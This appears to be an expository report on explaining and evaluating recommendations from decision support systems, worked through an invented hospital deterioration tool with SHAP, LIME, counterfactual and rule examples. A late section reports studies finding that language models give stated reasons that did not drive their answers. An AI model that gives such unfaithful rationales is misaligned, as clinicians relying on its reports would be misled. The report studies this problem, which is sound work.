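# Explaining a single AI recommendation and evaluating the whole model in decision support systems

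## The questions a recommendation raises and who asks them

A decision support system is software that gives a recommendation, a score or a set of ranked options to a person who makes the final decision. Loan officers use these systems to predict whether an applicant will repay, judges use them when setting bail, and doctors use them to diagnose patients or plan treatment.

People who receive advice want to know the reasons for it, and developers tried to provide them long before the current wave of machine learning (fitting models to past data). Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies of explanations in advice-giving software. They trace the practice back to expert systems, rule-based programs that became popular decades ago, mainly in medicine. An expert system typically explained its advice by printing the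 chain of rules it had applied. Developers intended this explanation for the people receiving the advice, but non-experts often found the chain hard to follow, and in many cases it helped only the people who debugged the system.

### Advice and automation

A fully automated system acts on its own output. Nunes and Jannach give the example of a pricing algorithm that sets prices without human approval. A decision support system only recommends an action, and the person who decides must be able to reject the recommendation.

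United States law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software qualifies. Qualifying software may inform or influence a clinician's decision, but its makers must not intend it "to replace or direct" the clinician's judgment. The clinician must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

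The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It also points to automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on automated suggestions. This bias can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no prompt came. A tool that officially only advises may therefore come close to making the decision on a busy ward, and whether it does depends on the working conditions as much as on the software.

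### Who has to decide what

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking for whom. They distinguished six roles, from the system's creators to the people whose data trained it. A shorter list is enough for decision support, provided it groups people by the decision they face.

The operator is the person who decides a case, such as a clinician, air traffic controller or loan officer who must follow or overrule a recommendation. Tomsett and colleagues divide this role into an "operator" who handles the system and an "executor" who makes the decision. Their loan example shows why: a customer-facing employee may only pass on an outcome whose logic senior staff settled in advance. This report does not count such an employee as an operator, because they have no case to decide.

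Designers, meaning anyone who builds, tests, approves or maintains the model, make decisions about the model itself. They choose the training data, judge whether the model performs well enough for release, set the threshold at which it issues a recommendation, and withdraw it if it goes wrong.

A domain expert is a subject specialist whose knowledge goes into the model and who has to judge whether the model treats the subject sensibly. *Interpretable to Whom?* counts such specialists among the creators. They do not have to be the people who use the result. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023) describes paper and pulp plants where vibration analysts help develop predictive models, while machinery operators and site supervisors work with the output. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies,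 describes domain experts as people who know the field of application but little about AI.

Affected persons are the people about whom someone else makes the decision, such as patients, loan applicants, and defendants. They decide whether to accept the outcome, contest it, or change something to get a different one. Their interests may conflict with those of the other parties. For example, a lender may worry that an applicant who understands the scoring too well will game it.

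One person can hold several of these roles. A consultant may help build a tool and then use it on her own patients. Tomsett and colleagues report that they could not agree on who makes the decision in their medical example, since the doctor chooses which options to offer and the patient chooses among them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that professional titles can create false divisions between people who have much the same goals.

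### Four questions about a recommendation

Writing on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, often confuses the distinction between a single case and the whole model with the distinction between explaining and evaluating.

A case-level explanation, also called a local explanation, describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular case. A model-level explanation, or global explanation, describes how the model turns inputs into outputs in general. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Global vs Local Explanations*, illustrate the two with a small decision tree that recommends whether to play tennis. The tree checks the outlook first and, on sunny days, the humidity. The whole tree is a model-level explanation because a reader can use it to work out the recommendation for any day. A case-level explanation would be that the tree recommends playing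 today because it is sunny and the humidity is normal. A reader couldn't work out from this what the tree recommends on rainy days. Usage varies slightly, and Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, also count an explanation as local if it covers a small neighbourhood of similar inputs.

In a simple model, explaining one recommendation is closely related to explaining the whole model. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the example of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability. The weights explain how the model treats every case, and combining them with one case's values explains that case too. Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that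 opaque models, such as large neural networks, need separate techniques for each purpose, and that most of these techniques give approximate explanations.

Explaining how a model reached an output is different from evaluating how good that output is, even when the model is simple. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy" because an explanation can faithfully describe how a system reached a wrong answer, or misdescribe how it reached a correct one. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted two different types of model to 1,189 records from a heart disease dataset and compared which inputs each model relied on. Both gave high importance to chest pain and to the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram, as a cardiologist would hope. The authors caution that this agreement does not indicate predictive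 performance, which has to be measured on records not used in training. They had set none aside because their subject was explanation.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four questions.

| Question | Scope | Task | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | One case | Explaining | A case-level explanation, such as a list of the inputs that raised or lowered this score |
| Is this output right? | One case | Evaluating | The outcome of the case, once known; until then, indirect evidence |
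| How does the model work in general? | Whole model | Explaining | A model-level explanation, such as the weight of every input or a set of rules |
| How well does the model perform? | Whole model | Evaluating | A model-level evaluation, such as error rates over many cases with known outcomes |

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, gives a similar list under the heading of transparency: performance across patient groups, the uncertainty of predictions, explanations of the whole model and explanations of a particular decision. Liao and Varshney distinguish a narrow sense of explainability, which covers the model's internal workings, from a broad sense that also includes training data, performance and uncertainty. They prefer the broad sense because users ask about all of these, which is a good reason to group them. But a reader who sees only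 the word "explainable" in a product description cannot tell which of the four questions the product addresses.

"Is this output right?" is hard to answer at the moment of decision because nobody knows the outcome yet. When the output is a probability, even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether it was right. If a tool puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 13% and the patient does deteriorate, the estimate may still have been sound, since about 13 in every 100 such patients should. An operator who has to act before the outcome is known must rely on indirect evidence, such as facts about the case that the model lacks or the tool's record on similar cases. It also matters whether the case lies within the operating domain, the range of conditions for which designers built and tested the model. Phillips and colleagues want systems to flag cases outside that range and cases where confidence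 is too low. In their example, a program that identifies bird species should decline to name one when given a photograph of an apple or of a bird too blurred to make out.

### The usual division of labour

A common claim is that operators need to know why the model gave its output for a particular case, while designers need to know how the model works in general and how well it performs.

*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) makes roughly this division between developers, who want to understand how their models behave, and clinicians, who want the rationale for a prediction. Some interview evidence supports it. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), researchers asked 20 design practitioners at IBM what the users of their AI products wanted to know. Questions about why the system had produced a particular output came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Questions about performance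 repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Demand for a general account of the model was most prominent among people who worked in quality control or could adjust the model. These were designers' reports, however, and users might have ranked the questions differently. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), researchers did ask a group of nine doctors and research nurses about a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Of the sample questions the paper classifies, one concerns the output and four are "why" questions.

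Other sources do not fit the claim well. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk tool when she first learns to use it and the reasoning about a particular patient when she later treats that patient, so she asks different questions in the same role. The FDA recommends that clinicians receive both validation results and information specific to the patient. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), a study with non-expert users of a coronary heart risk model, most participants preferred the model-level explanation. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the claim, though a preference is weak evidence about decisions, and lay users are more like patients than clinicians.

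The claim also omits who should ask whether a particular output is right, although the operator's decision depends on the answer. Its defenders presumably assume that an operator who knows why the model gave an output can work out whether to believe it, but that is an empirical assumption and could be false.

### An invented hospital tool

The following example and its numbers are invented, but hospitals do use similar tools. *A Machine Learning Early Warning System* (2020) describes one that researchers validated in several Brazilian hospitals. The paper argues that reasons should accompany the tool's results because clinicians may distrust a prediction without them.

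The invented tool predicts whether a patient on a ward will deteriorate within a day. It recommends calling the intensive care team when the predicted risk is 20% or more. Four inputs go in, each of them 1 if present and 0 if absent: fast breathing, raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), age over 75, and asthma. The whole model fits on one line:

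log-odds = −3.0 + 1.2 (fast breathing) + 0.9 (raised lactate) + 0.7 (age over 75) − 1.0 (asthma)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the patient deteriorates divided by the probability that the patient does not. A score of zero is a 50% risk, and negative scores are lower risks. The probability for a log-odds score *z* is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A patient with none of the four inputs scores −3.0, a risk of just under 5%. The 20% threshold corresponds to a score of about −1.39.

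A patient under 75 with fast breathing, raised lactate and asthma has a score of −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 1.0 = −1.9 and a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or 13%. This is below 20%, so the tool does not recommend a call.

In the United States, this tool would probably count as a regulated device. The FDA is willing not to regulate some software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it still regulates such software when the prediction covers the next 24 hours.

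The formula's weight for asthma looks medically wrong. Because the weight is negative, a chronic disease of the airways lowers the estimated risk for a patient who is already breathing too fast, and lowers it by more than raised lactate increases it. Such an error is plausible, since Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a real risk model that learned to rate patients with asthma as lower-risk.

The doctor on the ward sees 13% and no recommendation to call. The output doesn't mention asthma, and without an alert she has no prompt to look further. The designer has the asthma weight of −1.0 in a file but may lack the medical training to find it odd. A lung specialist would probably object to it immediately, but someone has to show the specialist the weights first. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* describes such a routine in industry, where a domain expert spots an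 input that contributes too heavily and works with the machine learning engineer to correct it. The patient knows about the asthma but doesn't know that the tool counts it in his favour.

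## How a single recommendation is broken down

The doctor needs a case-level explanation to find out how the invented hospital tool arrived at a 13% risk for her patient. The designer can produce one by dividing the score among the four inputs. The explanation can also be a change to the patient's data that would have reversed the recommendation, a rule that covers the case, a set of similar past patients, or a rationale written by a language model.

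### Dividing the score among the inputs

An attribution is a number for each input that shows how much the input moved this output away from a stated baseline. The usual baseline is the model's average output, so the designer has to know how common each input is. Suppose that 30% of the hospital's patients have fast breathing, 20% have raised lactate, 40% are over 75 and 10% have asthma. The average score is then

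−3.0 + 1.2 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.40 − 1.0 × 0.10 = −2.28

Each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

| Input | Patient's value | Average value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 1 | 0.30 | 1.2 × 0.70 = +0.84 |
| Raised lactate | 1 | 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.80 = +0.72 |
| Age over 75 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.7 × (−0.40) = −0.28 |
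| Asthma | 1 | 0.10 | −1.0 × 0.90 = −0.90 |

The attributions add up to +0.38, the difference between the baseline of −2.28 and the patient's score of −1.90. Asthma has the largest attribution, so a doctor reading this list would notice the odd weight right away. Age has a negative attribution even though the patient is under 75, because many of the patients in the average are older.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula for linear models with independent inputs. (They print the model's constant, here −3.0, as the baseline for that case, but the sum only works with the average output, which is also their general definition.) The formula is a special case of their method SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which applies to any model. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players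 who earned it together:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

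The order of the inputs matters when the effect of one depends on the others. This happens even in the hospital tool if the designer explains the risk instead of the log-odds. The designer starts from a baseline patient with none of the four inputs, whose risk is 4.7%, and adds the three findings one at a time. If asthma comes first, it lowers the risk by 2.9 percentage points, from 4.7% to 1.8%. If it comes last, it lowers the risk by 15.9 points, from 28.9% to 13.0%. Averaging over all six orders gives −8.8 points for asthma, +9.7 for fast breathing and +7.4 for raised lactate, which add up to the rise from 4.7% to 13.0%.

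Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The baseline and the attributions add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes in a way that leaves its contribution the same or larger. The proof establishes how to share the output once v(S) is defined, but how to define v(S) is contentious. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Each input requires a comparison for every set of the others, which is 8 sets with four inputs and more than half a million with twenty, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of those sets.

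### Fitting a simple model around the case

An older method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the method with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

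The software makes many variations of the case by switching off randomly chosen features, and it runs the original model on each variation. It gives more weight to variations that resemble the case, then fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this expression, f is the original model, z is a variation, z′ is the same variation written as a list of features switched on or off, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) falls as the distance D between the case x and the variation z grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls.

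The hospital patient has three findings to switch off, which gives eight versions of him. If all eight count equally, a linear surrogate for the risk has weights of +10.0 points for fast breathing, +7.7 for raised lactate and −8.5 for asthma. If σ is so small that only versions with a single finding removed matter, the weights become +8.7, +7.3 and −15.9. Someone has to choose σ, and here the choice nearly doubles the apparent role of asthma. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression returns the Shapley values under one particular weighting, which their Kernel SHAP method uses.

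The designer must also choose which output the surrogate imitates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that a linear surrogate fits log-odds more naturally than probabilities, but that its weights then describe a quantity further removed from the final decision. For the hospital tool, a surrogate for the log-odds would recover the weights 1.2, 0.9 and −1.0 whatever the value of σ.

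Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no linear surrogate will be accurate where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user, but this check can miss changes in the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on 120 cases and found that LIME's goodness of fit stayed almost the same across conditions in which its attributions differed.

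A surrogate can also describe too wide an area. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux (2021), in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations*, attribute this to the on-off switching, which can produce variations far from the original case. For a film recommender, they instead made small changes to a user's ratings and added real users with similar tastes. The resulting surrogates imitated the recommender at least as well as an earlier adaptation of LIME. A surrogate need not be linear. Fossemò and colleagues approximate a neural network that ranks recipes with logical rules, which translate readily into ordinary language.

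### The baseline and correlated inputs

Computing an attribution requires comparing the case with something else, and different comparisons give different lists of reasons. Each row of the following table explains the same score of −1.90 from the same model.

| Comparison | Baseline | Fast breathing | Raised lactate | Age over 75 | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient in the hospital | −2.28 | +0.84 | +0.72 | −0.28 | −0.90 |
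| Patient with none of the four inputs | −3.00 | +1.20 | +0.90 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Average patient on a ward where 80% have asthma | −2.98 | +0.84 | +0.72 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Average patient in the hospital, allowing for correlation | −2.28 | +0.63 | +0.93 | −0.28 | −0.90 |

The explanation ranks asthma first when it compares the patient with the hospital average, but ranks fast breathing first when the comparison is a patient with none of the inputs. When the comparison is with patients on the respiratory ward, asthma ranks last because nearly everyone there has it. The doctors best qualified to spot the model's mistaken weight on asthma would therefore hardly see it in the explanation.

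*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) draws the same lesson from weather and climate models, where a variable may appear important only because it lies furthest from the chosen baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely offer a neutral baseline, and that moving from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. An attribution can also depend on cases quite unlike the one being explained. For *VARSHAP* (2025), researchers changed how inputs related to outcomes in one distant group of cases, and SHAP's attribution for one input of an unaffected case went from positive to negative.

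The last row of the table shows what happens when the inputs are correlated. Suppose that every patient with raised lactate also has fast breathing, and that 20% of patients have both, 10% have fast breathing alone and 70% have neither. Together the two inputs contribute 0.54 to the average score. Someone who first learns that lactate is raised can infer fast breathing, so the expected combined contribution rises by 1.56 to 2.1. Someone who already knows that breathing is fast expects 1.8, so learning that lactate is raised adds only 0.30. Raised lactate is assigned the mean of these two gains, 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.63 for fast breathing, so raised lactate is now the leading input.

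Statisticians call the attributions in the last row conditional, because they account for how the inputs are related. Marginal attributions, as in the first row, ignore these relationships. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much the two can differ. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left body mass index out of the model. Conditional attributions still assigned part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs the model used. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls this kind of result misleading.

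The marginal approach requires the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as raised lactate with normal breathing in the example above. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) warns that the model must then extrapolate into regions where it had little or no training data.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and tested this on two tasks. For loan applicants, they set inputs to the average one at a time, in the order of the attributions. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal order. In a search among 1,000 genes, 40 of which they had made relevant to a simulated drug response, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) similarly recommends marginal values for finding faults in a model, while conditional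 values can reveal hidden dependencies.

The doctor wants to know what the tool computed, so marginal attributions suit her better. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) supports this with a causal argument. It distinguishes a person's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. Changing one entered number does not change the others, however closely the real properties are linked.

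### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The usual procedure is to search for the smallest change that moves the case across the decision threshold. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They discuss using them to understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future.

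Without asthma, the hospital patient would score −0.9, a risk of 29%, and the tool would recommend a call. This counterfactual shows the fault in the model more plainly than the attribution of −0.90 does. If the patient were instead over 75 and still had asthma, he would score −1.2, a risk of 23%, which also crosses the threshold. Both counterfactuals are correct and change one input, but only the first would make a doctor suspicious. Software that displays a single counterfactual has to choose between them.

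Counterfactuals also distinguish inputs that determined the recommendation from inputs that only changed the score. Fast breathing has an attribution of +0.84, but removing it would not change the recommendation, because the risk is already too low for a call.

A rule explanation, or anchor, names a few inputs that, if left unchanged, almost always keep the output the same even when the other inputs change. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) measures the quality of such a rule by a probability. For a set K of inputs and a case x, this is the probability that the model gives x and a random case z the same label, given that z agrees with x on K. If it is 1, K is a sufficient reason.

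For the hospital patient, asthma together with being under 75 is a sufficient reason for not recommending a call. Even with fast breathing and raised lactate, such a patient scores at most −1.9. Asthma alone is almost sufficient. The tool recommends a call for patients with asthma only if they have all three other inputs, as 2.4% of them do if the inputs are independent. "If asthma, then no call" therefore holds for 97.6% of patients with asthma, compared with about 86% of all patients for whom the tool recommends no call.

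*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced an algorithm that searches for these rules in any classifier. A rule's conditions show which other cases it covers, whereas a list of attributions doesn't show how different a patient can be before the list stops applying. In the paper's user study, participants given rules predicted a model's output on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than those given linear explanations or none.

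Koriche and Bounia report that rules with a probability of 1 are often too long to be useful, because people can keep only about four or five interacting variables in mind. Finding the best short rule for a single case is computationally hard, even when the model is a decision tree. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide continuous measurements into bands, which can create arbitrary cut-offs, and that it may find no rule if the required precision is too high.

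### Similar past cases

Doctors often reason from earlier patients, and some systems support this by retrieving similar cases. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* describes software that finds the ten participants in a dementia dataset who are most similar to the patient and shows how their cognitive test scores changed over up to six years. The blood cancer tool in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* compares written clinical histories, discards cases below a minimum similarity, and returns two by default. For sepsis, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* used a patient's 100 nearest neighbours to identify the features that were typical of the group and those that made the patient unusual.

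How much these cases explain depends on whether they produced the prediction. In case-based reasoning, the program derives its answer from the retrieved cases, so in *CogCBR*, which uses this approach for gait screening, the cases can serve as the explanation. In other systems, a separate model makes the prediction and similar cases are shown beside it. *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* shows a neural network's prediction for a patient together with a prediction from similar patients. The two can differ, and then the similar patients are better regarded as a second opinion than as an explanation. In both designs, somebody must decide what counts as similar and how many cases to retrieve.

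Unlike attributions, past cases have known outcomes. Suppose the hospital's records contain 40 patients with the same four input values, and 12 of them deteriorated. At a risk of 13%, we would expect about five. *Can surgeons trust AI?* suggests also showing whether the model's predictions for similar patients were right, which brings the explanation closer to an evaluation of the model.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and causes

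Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to a person. An explanation that lists asthma as a reason for low risk is faithful to the hospital tool, but a lung specialist would find it absurd. If the tool instead displayed "under 75, no immediate concern", the explanation would sound sensible but omit the main reason for the low score.

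Implausible explanations can be the most valuable ones because they can reveal faults in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A designer who chooses an explanation method because experts find its output sensible risks choosing one that hides this kind of fault.

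Neither property shows what causes what in the world. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial on 15 papers, stress that an attribution identifies a contribution to the model's output, but not, by itself, a causal mechanism or an effective treatment. Raised lactate adds 0.72 to the patient's score, but a drug that lowers lactate wouldn't necessarily make him safer, because lactate is a sign that his tissues lack oxygen, and the lack of oxygen would remain. Similarly, the negative number for asthma doesn't mean that asthma protects him. If doctors used to send patients with asthma to intensive care early, the records would show fewer deteriorations among them on the wards, and a model could learn this pattern without any information about the reason for it.

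Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They add that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often. The same caution applies to counterfactuals. "Without asthma, the risk would be 29%" is correct about the formula but unsupported as a claim about the patient's lungs.

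### How consistent attributions are

A basic test is to explain the same case twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case in four datasets without changing the model. Each run compared the case with a fresh sample of 100 others. They then counted how often two runs disagreed about the three most important inputs by more than a reference level derived from randomly shuffled rankings. For neural networks, the least stable type of model, this happened in 24% of comparisons on income data, 28% and 30% on two smaller datasets about credit and diabetes, and 49% on a large credit dataset.

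On the large credit dataset, even the top input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A loan applicant could receive a different main reason for a refusal if the lender ran the software again. On the two smaller datasets, the top input differed only about 4% of the time. Explanations were generally steadier for confident predictions, but for some models on the large credit dataset they were less steady.

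The available remedies help in part. A better sampling method reduced disagreement about the top input from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the sample with a fixed summary of the data made repeated runs agree, but 78% to 90% of the top-three lists then differed substantially from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting the spread. A single run over 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours, or roughly ten seconds per case, so five runs would take nearly a minute per case. That seems practical for one patient, but less so for a lender with thousands of applications a day. Simple models like the hospital tool avoid the problem because computing their attributions requires no sampling.

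Another test compares the explanations of nearly identical cases. A jump in the attributions can reflect a real jump in the model's output. In the hospital tool, when a patient turns 76, the attribution for age changes from −0.28 to +0.42 and the output rises from 13% to 23%. A change in the explanation is more worrying when the prediction stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested for this by sorting numerical inputs into bins, which slightly alters how the data describe a case. With three bins, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically shifted, while many predictions barely changed. The shift was enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking, but the top three stayed the same. With five or more bins, LIME's attributions changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data, so a user could not have distinguished the effect of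 binning from LIME's run-to-run variation.

Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In the best-known measurement, cited by Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Later work has refined but not overturned this finding. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, shows that two versions of SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether an input raised or lowered the output. Its developers treat agreement between methods as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but caution that agreement doesn't prove the relationship correct or causal. For example, all the methods could agree on the asthma weight without showing that it reflects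 a causal effect.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is right, because each answers a slightly different question. They propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers state the baseline and the other assumptions behind an attribution. This would settle many disagreements in theory, but an operator on a busy ward is unlikely to read the checklist. The designer therefore has to choose the question in advance and label the answer, for instance as "compared with the average patient in this hospital".

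An explanation can also fail by not changing when it should. If a designer replaced the asthma weight of −1.0 with +0.3, the attribution would correctly change from −0.90 to +0.27. Researchers run similar sanity checks on large neural networks by scrambling what the network has learned and seeing whether the explanation changes. Sarpong and Commey list failing these checks among the known problems of attribution methods. They also describe manipulations that can produce almost any desired attribution map while barely changing the prediction, which matters if whoever supplies the explanation has an interest in how it looks.

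### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent rationale for its recommendation. This rationale resembles a colleague's explanation more than a list of numbers does, but it is further removed from the computation. The model generates the rationale the same way it generates any other text, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the recommendation.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features could steer a model's answers without being mentioned in its explanations. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also made up justifications after the fact in response to realistic prompts with no planted bias, at rates that varied widely between models.

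Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested medical rationales directly. They gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. Then they deleted one named concept at a time from the question and asked again. In one case, GPT-4o-mini based its answer about a newborn partly on facial abnormalities and partly on a heart defect. Deleting the facial abnormalities made no difference, while deleting the heart defect changed the answer. Over all models and questions, only 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when the researchers removed them. (The scores in the preprint's table average 25%, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion.)

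This doesn't show that the other three quarters of the reasons were false. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and an X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without one of the three, even though all three were reasons for it. Such redundancy may explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Chance may also contribute, because a model that gives inconsistent answers will sometimes change its answer after a deletion that didn't cause the change. Bolla and colleagues describe the method as a test of how outputs respond to deletions, not as a view of the model's internal workings. Most of the six models were also fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026.

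In the same study, any two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they named overlapped by only 9%. Even a single model often named different concepts when asked the same question again. If a hospital runs two language models and treats their agreement as confirmation, the models may be giving unrelated justifications for the same answer.

The evidence on language models' explanations of their own answers is mixed. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that finds their counterfactual explanations unreliable and a 2026 paper that finds their self-explanations help predict what they will do. A rationale could well be informative on average and still be wrong in a particular case.

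An operator can still use a written rationale as an argument. She can check each stated fact against the patient's record and judge whether the facts support the conclusion, as she would with advice from a colleague. She can't safely use it to work out what the model overlooked, or what it would have recommended if the lactate result had been normal. To find out the latter, someone has to change the lactate result and run the model again.

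Designers can avoid part of the problem by restricting what the language model does. Stan and colleagues describe a nutrition system in which a structured database of diseases, nutrients and foods determines the recommendation, and the language model only puts the validated result into words. The hospital could likewise have a language model only phrase the four attributions. The sentence about asthma would then rightly sound strange to the doctor.

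## What an operator needs to know about the case at hand

An attribution, a counterfactual, a rule and a set of past patients can all explain the same recommendation, but a doctor on a ward won't have time to read all four. Designers can decide what to show her by starting from her options, which are to follow the recommendation, reject it, look for more information, or pass the case to someone else. Information about the case is useful if it could change her choice.

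By this test, an operator needs to know:

- which inputs the system used
- which inputs are missing or wrong
- which factors decided the output
- how much confidence the output deserves
- whether the case lies inside the operating domain
- which alternatives the system considered.

### How each item affects the decision

Suppose the invented hospital tool assesses a second patient. He is under 75, breathes fast and doesn't have asthma, and nobody has measured his lactate. If the tool treats the missing result as normal, it gives him a score of −3.0 + 1.2 = −1.8 and a risk of 14%, and doesn't recommend a call. If his lactate is raised, the score is −0.9, the risk is 29%, and a call is advisable. A doctor who sees only "14%" will probably follow the advice, but seeing "lactate missing: 14% if normal, 29% if raised" would give the doctor a reason to order the test.

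The list of inputs also shows her what the tool's estimate leaves out. No input describes how the patient looks, so if she finds him grey and confused, she should put his risk above the estimate. She should not raise it for his fast breathing, because the estimate already includes that.

The factors that decided the output can give the operator a reason to reject it, as with the first patient, whose asthma lowered his predicted risk to 13%.

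That 13% is the patient's estimated risk and doesn't show how strong the evidence for the estimate is. To judge that, the doctor could look at the tool's record. If, as before, 12 of 40 past patients with the same input values deteriorated, the observed rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%, so the tool's estimate is probably too low for patients like him. If the hospital had only four such patients, one of whom deteriorated, the interval would run from about 5% to 70% and the record would hardly help her.

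The operating domain matters most when the software does not show that a case lies outside it. Suppose the designers tested the tool only on adults, and a six-year-old is placed on the ward because of a bed shortage. A breathing rate that is fast for an adult can be normal at that age, but the formula would still return a risk estimate. The doctor should set that number aside and call a paediatrician, and an on-screen warning would remind her to do so.

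When a system chooses among several actions, the operator needs to know why it rejected the alternatives. An air traffic control tool that proposes turning one of two converging aircraft may have also considered a change of altitude. If the controller first thought of a climb and can see that the tool ruled it out because of a third aircraft, he knows why his idea wouldn't work.

### Operational explainability in aviation

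The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the explanations that pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for understandable information for end users about how a system reached its results. It covers the explanations that developers and later investigators need separately, in objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09.

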